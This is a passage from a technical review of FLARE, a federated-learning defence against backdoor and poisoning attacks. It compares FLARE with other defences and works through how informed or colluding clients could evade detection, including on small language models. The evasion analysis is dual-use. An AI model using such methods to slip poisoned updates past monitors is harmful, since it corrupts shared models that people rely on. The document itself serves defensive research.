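In every row, FLARE's accuracy under attack stayed within two percentage points of its accuracy without one. On CIFAR-10, it was 67.5% under the second attack and 67.0% without an attack, which indicates that half-point differences are within the variation between runs.

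FLTrust performed about as well as FLARE on Fashion-MNIST but did worse than random guessing on the tissue images. Wang and colleagues suggest that FLTrust's cosine similarity becomes meaningless when a model has a huge number of parameters. Their own networks don't fit this explanation, because the one for Fashion-MNIST has 3.4 million parameters and the one for tissue images has about half a million.

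The attack may not be the cause either, because the published comparison without an attack leaves out FLTrust. In one backdoor test on the same images, FLTrust's accuracy on clean data was only 50.5%, possibly because the server's own training data was too limited to give a useful direction. FLARE's lead over FLTrust on these images is therefore weak evidence that it is the better method. FLARE's lead over Bulyan under the second attack, 77.5% against 74.1%, is smaller but easier to interpret, since Bulyan reached 75.1% without an attack.

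### Census records and object detection

In the journal version, Wang and colleagues added a test on Census Income, a dataset of 48,842 adults. The model uses details such as age, education and type of work to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. It has two hidden layers of 256 units and reached 85.4% accuracy without an attack. The malicious client used the Krum-targeted backdoor to reverse the prediction for chosen records.

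Without a defence, the model's confidence in the attacker's label exceeded 50% in 12 of the 20 rounds. With FLARE, it stayed around 20%, and the attack failed in every round. This result extends the evidence beyond images and convolutional networks, but it covers only one attack, and the 20 rounds are not independent tests because they belong to one training process.

The other addition uses the object detector YOLOv5. Ten clients held a total of 6,772 pictures of military and civilian vehicles. Three of the clients drew a row of white crosses over civilian cars in their training pictures and labelled those cars as military. The server had five probes, all pictures of tanks.

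Wang and colleagues show results for four pictures of civilian cars with the crosses added. The model labelled all four as military without FLARE and all four correctly with it. They picked the pictures for illustration and give no success rate for the whole test set. Even if the four had been a random sample, these results would be compatible with a true success rate of about 50%. The study shows that a server can apply FLARE to an object detector, but it provides little evidence of how reliably this works.

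### The number and choice of probes

The finding that seven probes are enough comes from tests on Fashion-MNIST with one backdoor attack, so it isn't a general minimum. The YOLOv5 study used only five probes.

The content of the probes may matter more than their number. A probe reveals more of a backdoor when it shares more features with the poisoned inputs. If an attacker relabels striped shirts, the model's outputs should change more on pictures of shirts than on pictures of ankle boots, and seventy pictures of boots may reveal no more than seven. Wang and colleagues don't specify the probes' class or report what happens when it changes, so the six zeros could mean that any class works or that the one they used happened to suit these attacks.

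The YOLOv5 study is weak evidence that the probes need not show the attacked class, because its probes showed tanks and the backdoor concerned cars. But tanks and military cars probably share many features. A more convincing test would repeat the same attack with each of the ten classes as the probe set and report the worst result.

The server could instead take one probe from each class, which makes it more likely that at least one resembles the poisoned inputs. But MMD averages over the probes, so a change on one probe has less effect. Suppose the poisoned model changes its hidden vector on only one of ten probes. The average embedding then moves a tenth as far as that vector's embedding, so the squared MMD is at most 0.02. If all ten vectors start close together and move together to a distant point, the squared MMD can be close to 2.

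Computing MMD separately for each class and keeping the largest value would avoid this. But honest clients whose data lacks a class may also stand out on that class, so the server would need to allow for larger differences among honest clients.

Wang and colleagues argue that the server should be able to find a few suitable public examples on the internet because it knows the task and the categories. This seems reasonable for clothing or vehicles. Suitable tissue images are harder to find because laboratories stain and scan their samples differently. If the probes look unlike anything in the clients' data, training does little to make the honest clients' models produce similar outputs on them, and a poisoned model is then harder to distinguish from the rest.

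### Tests with other attacks and larger models

In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) compared backdoor attacks and defences under common conditions. They criticise FLARE and FLTrust for changing the usual procedure or giving the server clean data, which they consider incompatible with federated learning's promise of privacy. Their benchmark assumes the server has no clean data, and its main results do not include FLARE.

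The privacy objection depends on where the probes come from. If one hospital volunteers ten images with its patients' consent, the other hospitals' data stays private. Public images expose no client's data. The objection is stronger for phone keyboards, where realistic probes would be messages that somebody typed.

The benchmark is useful here mainly because its conditions are more demanding than those of FLARE's tests. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, which is much larger than the network of about 110,000 parameters in FLARE's tests. They gave 100 clients different mixes of classes and selected ten clients in each round. The attack began after 2,000 rounds of honest training and lasted 300 rounds, whereas FLARE's attackers took part from the start of a 20-round process.

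An attack that starts late in training could be easier or harder for FLARE to detect. Honest models change little once training has nearly converged, so a poisoned one should stand out more. But a well-trained network already has many features the attacker can use, so planting the backdoor may require a smaller change.

Some attacks exploit this by optimising the trigger. In IBA, one of the attacks in the benchmark, a small network generates a trigger that resembles the target class's natural features as the global model represents them. Dao and colleagues found that this trigger already worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attacker had poisoned any update. Comparing clients can't reveal this initial weakness, because the honest models have it too. Once poisoning began, IBA reached a 100% success rate against all six anomaly detectors on CIFAR-10.

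Edge-case backdoors are also hard to detect with clean probes, because the rare inputs that trigger them may share few features with ordinary ones. In the benchmark's tests on handwritten characters, Krum limited a fixed-patch backdoor to a 0.2% success rate, but an edge-case backdoor still succeeded 96.5% of the time.

DeepSight, which looks for backdoors partly by comparing the models' outputs on random inputs, also did worse against edge cases, detecting 56.7% of the malicious updates with the edge-case backdoor compared with 93.7% of those with the fixed patch. On CIFAR-10, it detected only about a tenth of the malicious updates with the fixed patch. Fewer than 7% of the updates it flagged were malicious, whereas flagging updates at random would have given about 15%. These results show that a defence that inspects models can work well on one task and fail on another, but they don't predict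 how FLARE would perform, because DeepSight differs from FLARE in its inputs and most of its method.

Neurotoxin's effect on clean probes is less clear. This attack makes backdoors last longer by changing weights that honest updates leave almost untouched. Some of these weights may multiply features that are rarely active, so changing them would not affect the representations of clean probes. Others may be in constant use but already well trained, and changing those would alter the representations.

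Comparing both parameters and hidden vectors would catch some changes that one comparison alone would miss. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) does this in GeminiGuard, a defence intended for clients with different data. Using both comparisons would help against a backdoor that needs a larger parameter change to keep the representations of clean inputs the same, like the change of (0, 0, 2) in the shirt example.

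The relative strength of the older defences also depends on the attack. In the benchmark, the fixed-patch backdoor succeeded on 5.1% of CIFAR-10 inputs against Krum and on 58.2% against plain averaging. In FLARE's tests on the same dataset, Krum was the weakest defence, with attack success rates of 96.7% and 100%. Unlike the benchmark's patch attack, the attacks in FLARE's tests disguised their parameters to pass rules like Krum. FLARE therefore can't be expected to beat Krum by such a large margin under every attack.

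FLARE's published tests include no language model. Dao and colleagues attacked two: a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments, and ALBERT, a transformer that classified the sentiment of tweets. With plain averaging, model replacement reached a success rate above 95% on both, and the rate stayed at that level for 200 rounds after the attack ended. Both models are tiny by current standards, with fewer than 20 million parameters.

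A server could apply FLARE to a next-word predictor by running every local model on a few clean sentences and comparing the hidden vectors from just before the prediction. The backdoor in the Reddit test made the model complete "pasta from Astoria tastes" with "delicious". Clean sentences about restaurants might reveal this backdoor even if sentences about unrelated topics, such as football, do not.

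The choice of words in the probes matters even more because the Reddit model uses the same weights to encode an input word and to predict that word. In FLARE's image networks, an attacker can change the classification layer without affecting the hidden vectors. In the Reddit model, changing the weights for "delicious" would also change the hidden vectors, but only for texts that contain the word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, ten short probes would probably not include it.

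## Whether honest clients with unusual data can be told from attackers

Poisoning can make a model's output vectors stand apart from the others, but so can honest training on data that no other client has. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that novel honest data is sometimes hard to distinguish from malicious behaviour. The two separate cleanly only if honest models differ less from one another than from poisoned ones. If R_i is client i's set of output vectors, the condition is

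largest MMD(R_i, R_j) over honest i, j < smallest MMD(R_i, R_a) over honest i and malicious a

The left side is the spread within the honest group, and the right side is the gap between the honest group and the attackers. When clients' data differ more, the left side grows, but the right side does not necessarily grow.

If the condition holds and each honest client has enough honest neighbours to use up its votes, no honest client votes for an attacker. A weaker condition is also enough. With ten clients and five votes each, every honest client needs only five honest neighbours closer to it than any attacker. But neither condition guarantees that an honest client receives any votes.

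### A hospital with a rare class

Suppose ten hospitals train a tissue classifier. Eight see similar patients, one is the only hospital with images of a rare tumour, and one is malicious. Their models have roughly these distances:

- 0.1 between two ordinary hospitals
- 0.3 between an ordinary hospital and the rare-tumour hospital
- 0.4 between an ordinary hospital and the attacker
- 0.5 between the rare-tumour hospital and the attacker

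The separation condition holds, because 0.3 is less than 0.4. But each ordinary hospital casts all five of its votes for other ordinary hospitals, because seven of them are at a distance of only 0.1. The rare-tumour hospital and the attacker also vote for ordinary hospitals, so neither receives any votes. At FLARE's temperature of 1, each gets at most 0.02% of the weight, compared with 10% under plain averaging.

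Even if a ninth ordinary hospital replaced the attacker, the rare-tumour hospital would still get no votes and at most 0.04% of the weight. More attackers would help it, because FLARE gives each client votes equal to half the number of clients, however many are honest. With four attackers, each of the five remaining ordinary hospitals would have only four other ordinary hospitals to vote for and would give its last vote to the rare-tumour hospital.

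This hospital's loss of influence harms patients with the rare tumour at all ten hospitals, because no other client can train the model to recognise it. Chance differences in votes between similar clients tend to even out over many rounds, but this hospital loses influence in every round. Overall accuracy barely falls, because few test images show the tumour.

The choice of probes can hide or exaggerate the difference. If all ten probes show a common tissue, the rare-tumour hospital's output vectors may look ordinary, and it may get its fair share of votes. If the probes show the rare tumour, only that hospital's model has learned to recognise them, so it will stand out even more. A client without images of the probes' class can stand out too, because its local training can only make the model less likely to predict that class.

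MMD is symmetric, so it doesn't show which of two models is right. The only model that classifies a rare tumour correctly can look as suspicious as a poisoned one.

### FLARE's test with uneven data

Wang and colleagues repeated their two backdoor attacks on Fashion-MNIST with non-IID data. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Rule targeted | Krum | Median | Trimmed mean | Bulyan | FLARE |
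|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 75.0 | 53.3 | 13.3 | 71.6 | 1.6 |
| Median | 100 | 86.7 | 75.0 | 88.3 | 5.0 |

FLARE did much better than the four parameter-space rules, although neither attack had succeeded against it when the data were evenly divided. All ten figures are consistent with 60 trials, in which case FLARE let through one attack in the first row and three in the second. The trimmed mean did better on the uneven data against the Krum-targeted attack, whose success rate fell from 43.3% to 13.3%.

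The clients' data in the FLARE test differed only mildly. According to the journal version, Wang and colleagues sorted the 60,000 training images by class, cut them into 200 blocks of 300 and gave each of the ten clients 20 blocks. Each client ended up with eight to ten of the ten classes, 8.7 on average. In 2016, McMahan and colleagues divided handwritten digits into 200 such blocks but gave 100 clients two blocks each, so most clients had only two digits. The average class in the FLARE test was present at nearly nine of the ten clients, so the test almost certainly had no client like the rare-tumour hospital.

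The conference version describes a different split, in which every client has the same unspecified number of classes, below ten. Yet both versions report the same ten success rates. Two experiments are unlikely to produce identical results, so at least one description is probably wrong, and the data may have been more uneven than the journal version indicates.

Neither version reports how often FLARE gave honest clients little weight, or how accurate the global model was in this test. The results are evidence that FLARE can keep a backdoor out when data are somewhat uneven, but they don't show whether doing so harms honest clients with unusual data.

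### Detectors on more uneven data

Researchers often make clients' data differ more by using a Dirichlet distribution to divide each class among the clients at random. A lower parameter makes the division more uneven. With 40 clients and a parameter of 0.5, a class is about as concentrated as if 14 clients shared it equally. With a parameter of 0.1, it is as concentrated as if four or five clients did. Assigning FLARE's blocks at random concentrates each class as much as if seven of its ten clients shared it equally.

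Wang and colleagues report no Dirichlet test of FLARE, so the closest evidence comes from other detectors. Dao and colleagues used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 in their CIFAR-10 benchmark. The table gives results, in percent, for three of the detectors in that benchmark against the fixed-patch backdoor, which had a 58.2% success rate with plain averaging.

| Detector | Malicious updates caught | Flagged updates that were malicious | Attack success rate |
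|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5 | 4.1 | 84.2 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6 | 10.7 | 81.6 |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0 | 83.0 | 12.2 |

FLAME, which clusters updates by direction, did worse than no defence. Only 4.1% of its flags were correct, compared with about 15% for random flagging, so it removed honest clients at a higher rate than malicious ones. However, *FLAME* (2021) reports that the method works well on highly non-IID data and reduces one backdoor attack's success rate to zero on every dataset tested.

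*Coward* (2025) suggests how a detector can rank honest clients as more suspicious than an attacker. In its experiments with uneven data, the malicious client's updates were slightly smaller than most honest ones and pointed in no unusual direction. Some honest clients had a lot of data from few classes, and their large updates looked more suspicious than the attacker's.

Dao and colleagues' results don't establish that uneven data caused FLAME's failure, because Multi-Krum did well on the same data. The malicious updates must usually have been further from the rest than the honest ones were. The researchers also told Multi-Krum how many malicious updates each round contained. But a real server would have to guess, and if it always assumed two attackers, it would discard two honest clients' updates in every round without an attack.

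BackdoorIndicator is closer to FLARE because it tests the models' behavior. The server trains the global model to give chosen labels to unfamiliar images. Backdoor training tends to preserve those labels, so the server then checks whether each local model still gives them. Against an attack that divides the patch among several clients, BackdoorIndicator caught every malicious update, but only 13.7% of the updates it flagged were malicious, which is about the same result as flagging every client.

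*Coward* found that honest models can score high on this kind of check even when the server has planted nothing. FLARE should be less prone to this problem because its probes resemble the clients' data, so honest models are more likely to agree on them. That advantage shrinks when some clients have never trained on the probes' class.

### Comparing a client with its own past

A client with unusual data differs from the others, but it should differ in much the same way each time. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RECESS Vaccine for Federated Learning*, use this consistency to separate honest outliers from attackers. Their defence, RECESS, tests each client as follows:

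1. The server takes the client's last update, scales it to length 1 and adds noise to a tenth of its entries until its cosine with the original reaches 0.95.
2. It sends this test update, t, to the client as if it were the combined update of all clients.
3. The client applies it, trains on its own data and returns a new update, g.
4. The server computes the client's abnormality, −cos(t, g) / ‖g‖.
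5. It subtracts a tenth of the abnormality from the client's trust score, which starts at 1, and excludes the client if the score reaches zero.

The server weights the remaining clients by a softmax of their trust scores. The rare-tumour hospital should pass, because its data keeps its updates pointing in a similar direction each round. The attackers that Yan and colleagues studied compute their updates from those of honest clients, so the direction of the attackers' updates changes more between rounds.

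The main non-IID test of RECESS used FEMNIST, with each client holding one writer's characters. A fifth of the clients were malicious and knew the honest clients' updates. Across five untargeted attacks, accuracy ranged from 79.6% to 81.5% with RECESS, from 71.5% to 80.8% with FLTrust, and from 57.2% to 81.5% with the trimmed mean.

This is good evidence that RECESS resists these attacks, but weaker evidence that it preserves what unusual clients contribute. Without an attack, RECESS reached 82.3% accuracy, while the trimmed mean reached 82.2% even though it discards extreme values by design. Yan and colleagues don't report accuracy for the most unusual writers, or how many honest FEMNIST clients RECESS penalised.

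Yan and colleagues intend their abnormality formula to score larger updates as more abnormal, but it does so only when the cosine is positive. At a cosine of −0.5, an update of length 1 has an abnormality of 0.5, while one of length 10 has only 0.05. A client that moves the model in the wrong direction can therefore look less suspicious by sending a larger update.

Consistency is a poor sign of honesty in a backdoor attack, because an attacker that trains on the same mislabelled images in every round has a stable goal, just as an honest hospital with rare tumour data does. The published RECESS experiments cover only untargeted attacks, though Yan and colleagues suggest that additional strategies could extend the method to backdoors.

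The test also pauses ordinary training while it runs and requires the server to reach the same client at least twice. Yan and colleagues note that clients in real systems often take part only once. The method is therefore more practical for a network of ten hospitals than for one of a million phones.

FLDetector, which also checks updates against a client's history, did poorly in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. Under each of the five attacks, it caught 20% of malicious updates, and 40% of the updates it flagged were malicious. A detector that removed the same five clients each time would produce the same figures if two of those clients were among the ten attackers.

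### Correcting updates instead of rejecting them

The server can also accept every update and limit how far it departs from a trusted direction. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, do this in a method called BR-DRAG. As in FLTrust, the server computes its own update, δ_0, from clean root data. It then replaces each client's update δ_i with

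v_i = (1 − λ_i) (‖δ_0‖ / ‖δ_i‖) δ_i + λ_i δ_0, where λ_i = c(1 − cos(δ_i, δ_0))

and averages the results with equal weights. The experiments with attackers used c = 0.5. At that setting, an update at right angles to δ_0 keeps half of its own direction, and one that points the opposite way becomes δ_0. FLTrust would ignore both.

Suppose the rare-tumour hospital's update has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with δ_0, and the updates from nine ordinary hospitals each have a cosine of 0.8. FLTrust gives the rare-tumour hospital's update a weight of 0.2 / 7.4 = 2.7%. BR-DRAG keeps 60% of the rescaled update at a weight of one tenth, which amounts to 6%. BR-DRAG therefore preserves more of the unusual hospital's update than FLTrust does, but it also keeps 6% of an attacker's update with the same cosine.

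Xiao and colleagues tested BR-DRAG with 40 clients, ten per round, and split the data unevenly among them using Dirichlet parameters of 0.1 and 0.5. When 30% of clients were malicious and reversed their updates on CIFAR-10, BR-DRAG's accuracy was 13.4% higher than FLTrust's at one level of unevenness and 9.8% higher at the other. BR-DRAG still converged with 60% malicious clients. The five attacks tested did not include a backdoor, the kind of attack for which keeping part of every update is riskiest.

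To isolate the effect of the correction, Xiao and colleagues replaced it with FLTrust's trust scores and left the rest of the method unchanged. Accuracy was lower, but the comparison isn't quite fair. FLTrust divides by the sum of the trust scores, whereas this variant divides by the number of clients, so low scores also make the model's steps smaller. This slows training, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

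The root data also create a problem for rare classes. When Xiao and colleagues removed three classes from their 3,000 root examples, accuracy fell, though it stayed above that of FLTrust with complete root data. The test used CIFAR-100 according to the paper's text but CIFAR-10 according to the figure caption, so the missing classes were either 3% or 30% of the total. If only one hospital has images of a tumour, the server's root data will probably lack it, and the correction will pull that hospital's update away from what only its images can teach the model.

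### Changes to a FLARE-like server

Clustering would let the server compare each client only with similar ones, so that specialist hospitals, for example, would be compared with each other. But the server can't see the clients' data, so it has to group them by their models, and attackers can form a group of their own. If the server accepts only large groups, it rejects small honest ones, and the only client with data from some class has no group to join. Each group also needs an honest majority, and three attackers among ten clients could outnumber the honest clients in a group of five.

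*GShield* (2025) clusters updates by direction and fits a Gaussian distribution to those it classifies as benign. This allows for natural variation and needs no clean data. But it is designed to filter out outliers and low-quality updates as well as malicious ones, so it may still exclude an honest hospital with data on a rare tumour. *FedLS*, a defence for network-intrusion detection, runs penultimate-layer representations through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct its input. It is meant for non-IID data, but it could still flag an honest client with a new kind of traffic as abnormal.

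Softer weights would reduce the harm to unusual clients but would not distinguish them from attackers. At a temperature of 4, the rare-tumour hospital's weight rises from 0.02% to 2.5%, and so does the attacker's, because clients with the same number of votes get the same weight at any temperature. Weights based on distance could favour the hospital, at a distance of 0.3, over the attacker, at 0.4, but they would favour the attacker if its distance were smaller.

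If the server could find probe examples for every class, including the rare ones, it could measure each client's distance on each class and judge the client by the median. The rare-tumour hospital would then not be penalised for differing on one class, but neither would an attacker whose backdoor affects only one class. Judging clients by their largest distance would penalise both.

If the probes are labelled, the server can check each model's accuracy as well as its distance from the others. If the rare-tumour hospital's model classifies the rare probes correctly and the other models don't, the server has a reason to keep the hospital's update. This would protect useful outliers from rejection, but it wouldn't show that they are safe, because a backdoored model can also classify clean probes correctly.

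Some defences avoid ranking clients. In *FLIP* (2022), honest clients reconstruct likely triggers and train their models to resist them. On MNIST, with Dirichlet parameters from 0.2 to 2.0, this reduced the success rate of a one-round backdoor attack from 76–93% to below 2%, while accuracy stayed above 97%. The attack's success rate was lowest, at 0.34%, on the most uneven split. The clients have to do more computing, and training against triggers offers no obvious protection from an untargeted attack.

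Xie and colleagues instead check how well they can reconstruct an update, to judge whether it could have come from genuine training. An honest client with unusual data should pass, since its training is genuine. But a backdoor attacker can also train normally on mislabelled images.

Suppose one hospital's pathologists honestly classify a borderline tissue as normal, and an attacker gives the same images the same label to plant a backdoor. If the hospital and the attacker train in the same way, they send identical updates, and no test of the updates can tell them apart. The server would need outside evidence, such as a second pathologist's reading of the slides.

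## Attackers who know the detector or act together

An attacker who knows that the server uses FLARE can train a poisoned model to produce outputs like those of honest models. Several attackers can also send nearly identical models, which the server counts as one another's neighbours. FLARE fails if a poisoned model can keep its backdoor while producing outputs like those of honest models, or if there are enough colluding attackers to win the vote.

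### FLARE's test against an informed attacker

Wang and colleagues tested the disguise by adding a fourth term to the attacker's training objective:

L(D_mal) + λ L(D_train) + ρ ‖δ_mal − δ̄_ben‖ + η d

The first three terms are those of the original backdoor attack. The new quantity d measures how far the poisoned model's penultimate-layer representations are from honest ones. For each class, the attacker averages the representations of its own training images, once with the poisoned model and once with a model that has the average honest update. It then adds up the differences between the two averages over all classes.

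Without a defence, the attack made the global model more than 90% confident in the attacker's label. With FLARE, that confidence stayed below 10% and the attack success rate fell to 0. The attacker counted as detected when its trust score was below average. This happened in every round except rounds 3 and 18, and the attack failed in those two rounds as well. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade FLARE and achieve its goal at the same time.

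The malicious model went undetected in only two rounds, which is weak support for that conclusion. Wang and colleagues infer that it had become harmless in both, but it may still have contained the backdoor, and a single round at a modest weight may not have been enough to pass it on to the global model. Running the two malicious local models on the attacker's chosen inputs would show whether they still contained the backdoor.

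The attacker may also have escaped in those rounds by luck. At the rate in the earlier vote-count example, a client that looked just like the honest ones would escape detection in about six rounds out of 20. This attacker escaped in only two, so its disguise was probably poor throughout.

The disguise may have been poor for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The attacker matched class averages, but FLARE compares sets of vectors, and two sets with the same average can differ in spread. The attacker also matched the averages on its own images instead of the server's ten probes, and averages over many images can match even when the vectors for ten particular images do not.

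The printed formula for d also can't be used for training as written, because it adds up differences between vectors without taking their lengths. The result is a vector, and training can only minimise a single number, so the experiments must have used some other version. If that version took the length only after adding up the differences across classes, differences in opposite directions would cancel, and the attacker could reach a low d without matching any class.

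Wang and colleagues give no values for λ, ρ and η and report only one version of the attack. If η is too small, the model remains easy to detect, and if it is too large, the backdoor may disappear. The test would need to cover a range of values to show whether any setting in between evades detection and keeps the backdoor. The test would also be more convincing if the attacker knew the probes and trained against the MMD.

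### What a successful imitation would gain

The earlier example of a spare hidden unit showed that perfect imitation is possible in principle. FLARE would give an attacker who achieved it far more influence than plain averaging does. Suppose nine honest clients' average embeddings, the points whose distances MMD measures, each lie a distance s from a common centre, in unrelated directions. Two honest clients are then about 1.4s apart, but an attacker at the centre is only s from each of them. The attacker would therefore be every honest client's nearest neighbour and get nine votes, while the honest clients would share the other 41 votes, or about 4.6 each.

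At FLARE's temperature of 1, the attacker would then have roughly 80% to 90% of the weight, depending on how evenly the honest clients share their votes. Under plain averaging it would have 10%. Raising the temperature to 4 would reduce the attacker's weight to about a quarter. The attacker in the published test tried to match the honest average, but its below-average trust scores in 18 rounds show that it did not get close.

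Imitation is harder in an untargeted attack, because the damage has to appear on ordinary inputs. However, FLARE's probes usually come from a single class. An attacker who knew which class was used could try to keep the model's behaviour normal on it while damaging performance on the other nine. The classes share most of the network's weights, so this might not work, but Wang and colleagues don't report testing it. Including probes from every class would make the attack harder.

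### Secret and changing probes

The server could keep the probes secret. The attacker in FLARE's adaptive test used its own images, so the test gives no evidence about an attacker who has obtained the probes.

FLARE's probes are hard to keep secret because the server trains the initial global model on them before sending the model to the clients. That model may assign almost any image to the probes' class, so a malicious client could identify the class by running the model on a few of its own images. The server can prevent this by using other images for the initial training. If the probes come from public data, an attacker may be able to find the same data.

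Changing the probes every round helps if the attacker's disguise works on most clean inputs but not all. Suppose it fails on 10% of them. A fixed set of ten random probes has a 35% chance of containing none of these inputs, and the attacker then goes undetected throughout training. With ten new random probes in each of 20 rounds, the chance that none of the 200 reveals a difference is less than one in a billion.

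In a typical round, only one of the ten probes would show the difference. That would barely raise the MMD, so the server could still miss it. Comparing the models on each probe separately would work better.

Using 200 probes also removes one of FLARE's advantages, that it needs very little data. The FedMID paper tests FLTrust with 100 clean examples, so a server with 200 could consider FLTrust, which doesn't require an honest majority.

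Secret or varied probes do not protect against an attacker who can imitate honest models on clean inputs in general. A malicious client has its own images, often thousands, from much the same distribution as the probes. If its model matches honest ones on all of these, it will probably match them on ten probes too. A cryptographic method can be public as long as its key is secret and hard to guess, but secret probes are a weak key because the attacker already has many similar images.

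### Tailored attacks on other defences

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested defences against an attacker that knows the server's rule, all its settings and every honest update before sending its own. FLARE's threat model also allows the attacker to see other clients' updates, but Wang and colleagues say the attacker typically estimates them with a model trained on its own clean data.

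Fenaux and colleagues broke all seven defences they tested, using one to four malicious clients out of 20. Their results show that a defence's success against older attacks is a poor guide to how it will perform against an attacker who has studied it. The seven defences compare or limit updates, or fine-tune the combined model, but none compares models' outputs on probes, so the results don't show that FLARE would fail.

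MASA is the most similar to FLARE of the methods that Fenaux and colleagues discuss. Its server makes each model unlearn the main task and measures how the model's error on clean data changes. Fenaux and colleagues argue that an informed attacker could evade this check, but they did not test this.

Their theory classifies backdoor attacks by the expected distance between malicious and honest updates. Outlier detectors are good at stopping attacks with a large distance, and fine-tuning on clean data is good at removing backdoors with a small one. A detector has to accept some variation to avoid rejecting honest clients, so an attacker can stay within the range it accepts. This informal argument also applies to distances between outputs, because honest models' outputs differ and FLARE has to tolerate differences of that size.

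Fenaux and colleagues recommend combining a detector with fine-tuning and report that their three best combinations withstood every attack they tried. Such a combination works if any backdoor that gets past the detector is weak enough for fine-tuning to remove.

FLARE may not meet that condition, because a model can match honest outputs on clean probes even if its parameters are far from honest ones. In the earlier shirt example, the weight change that left the clean shirt unaffected was larger than the one that disturbed it. The server would probably have to limit the size of updates too. It would also need more data, since Fenaux and colleagues used 2,000 clean images for fine-tuning in one experiment, while FLARE uses ten probes.

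### How many colluders the vote tolerates

Suppose ten clients, each with five votes, form two tight groups, one honest and one malicious. Each client votes for members of its own group first and gives any remaining votes to the other group.

With four colluders, each colluder gets three votes, as in the earlier example. Each colluder also gives its other two votes to honest clients, which brings the honest average to 38/6, or about 6.3. The table shows how this changes with the number of colluders. The last column uses FLARE's temperature of 1 and assumes that votes are spread evenly within each group.

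| Colluders among ten clients | Votes per colluder | Average votes per honest client | Colluders' combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 3 | 6.3 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 6.3 | 3 | 98% |

The vote protects the model well against four colluders but fails completely against six. With five, the two groups are the same size, so the vote can't identify the honest one. The server could skip the update whenever this happens, but then five attackers could block all training.

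Colluders can influence the model even when they lose the vote. If four colluders send identical models, they share the same two nearest honest clients, so their spare votes all go to those two. Those clients then have nine votes each, while the other four honest clients have five each. At a temperature of 1, the two favoured clients hold 96% of the weight. The colluders may be able to choose which clients benefit by making their models resemble those clients' models. This makes the global model depend mostly on two clients' data, though it doesn't let the colluders plant a backdoor.

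The same limit applies to larger groups. If each of n clients casts n/2 votes, the members of a tight honest group vote only for clients in that group as long as it has more than n/2 members.

### Why FLARE weakened near 30%

Wang and colleagues varied the share of malicious clients from 5% to 30%, using the Krum-targeted backdoor on Fashion-MNIST. The attack success rate stayed close to zero until the share reached about 30%, where FLARE began to weaken. In theory, the vote should tolerate any share below half.

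In the journal version, they attribute this to the way the server selected clients. They say that there were 50 clients in total, of which 15 were malicious, and that the server chose ten for each round. Although only 30% of all clients were malicious, a round could have a malicious majority by chance. The probability that exactly k of the ten are malicious is

P(k) = C(15, k) × C(35, 10 − k) / C(50, 10)

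where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. Adding the terms from k = 6 to k = 10 gives 3.0%. Over 20 rounds, the chance of at least one malicious majority is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Rounds in which exactly five of the ten are malicious are more common. Attackers make up at least half of the selected clients in 12.5% of rounds, and this happens at least once in 93% of 20-round runs.

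| Malicious clients out of 50 | Majority in a given round | Majority at least once in 20 rounds | Half or more in a given round | Half or more at least once in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 4% | 1.8% | 31% |
| 15 | 3.0% | 46% | 12.5% | 93% |
| 20 | 14.0% | 95% | 35.5% | over 99.9% |

These figures fit the reported pattern. Malicious majorities are rare when 20% of clients are malicious, but they occur in nearly half of all runs at 30%. Wang and colleagues also mention that all ten selected clients could be malicious, but this would happen about once in 3.4 million rounds. Small majorities are the main danger, since six colluders are enough to control the update.

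An attack can fail even with a malicious majority. The attackers' models must be similar enough to support one another, and later honest rounds may remove a backdoor planted early in training. A malicious majority near the end of training is more dangerous because fewer honest rounds follow it.

However, the published accounts differ on how many clients took part. The chart's caption, which Wang and colleagues also used in the conference version, gives a total of 20 clients. In both versions, every client takes part in every round by default. The percentages marked on the chart also fit 20 clients better than 50, because they rise in steps of five points, which is one client out of 20 but would be two and a half out of 50.

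If there were 20 clients and all took part, sampling can't explain the weakness, because six attackers would never be a majority. If the attackers' models and the honest models each formed a tight group, each attacker would get five votes and each honest client about 12. With full participation, the honest models must therefore have varied enough for some of their votes to go to attackers.

Honest clients are more likely to vote for an attacker when there are more attackers. In a group of 20, each client casts ten votes. With two attackers, an honest client has 17 honest neighbours and votes for an attacker only if at least eight of them are further away than that attacker. With six attackers, it has 13 honest neighbours, and only four need to be further away. Poisoned updates may also have entered the global model in earlier rounds, which would make honest models more like poisoned ones.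 An experiment in which every client participates and each client's vote count is recorded would help to distinguish these explanations.

If sampling was the cause, the server can reduce the problem by selecting more clients. With 20 of the 50 clients selected in each round, a malicious majority occurs in 0.2% of rounds, and about 4.5% of 20-round runs have at least one such round. In a large phone network where 30% of clients are malicious, a server could select 500 clients and almost never draw a malicious majority. But at the speed measured in FLARE's tests, each round would take nearly half an hour.

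### Attackers who do not coordinate

Gathering enough colluders may be difficult. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) point out in *XFED* that controlling 20% of a system with a million participants means controlling 200,000 devices. The attacker would also have to keep those devices in contact with one another, which firewalls might detect. In a small network of hospitals or companies, the attacker would have to break into several separately protected organisations. Fake clients are easier to create but must pass any identity checks the server uses.

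Mouri and colleagues therefore studied malicious clients that share an aim but exchange no information, as devices infected with the same malware might. In their default setup, 20% of clients were malicious. Their untargeted attack substantially lowered accuracy under most of the defences they tested, and FLTrust resisted it best. These defences all examine the updates themselves, and none compares models' outputs as FLARE does, so it is unknown how FLARE would perform against this attack.

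FLARE may have an advantage against untargeted attacks, which are easier to detect on clean probes, and against uncoordinated attackers, who may give one another few votes. Suppose six of ten clients are malicious, but each attacker's model is further from the other attackers' models than from the tight honest group. Each attacker then gives four of its five votes to the four honest clients. The honest minority wins, with nine votes each against an average of 2.3 for the attackers.

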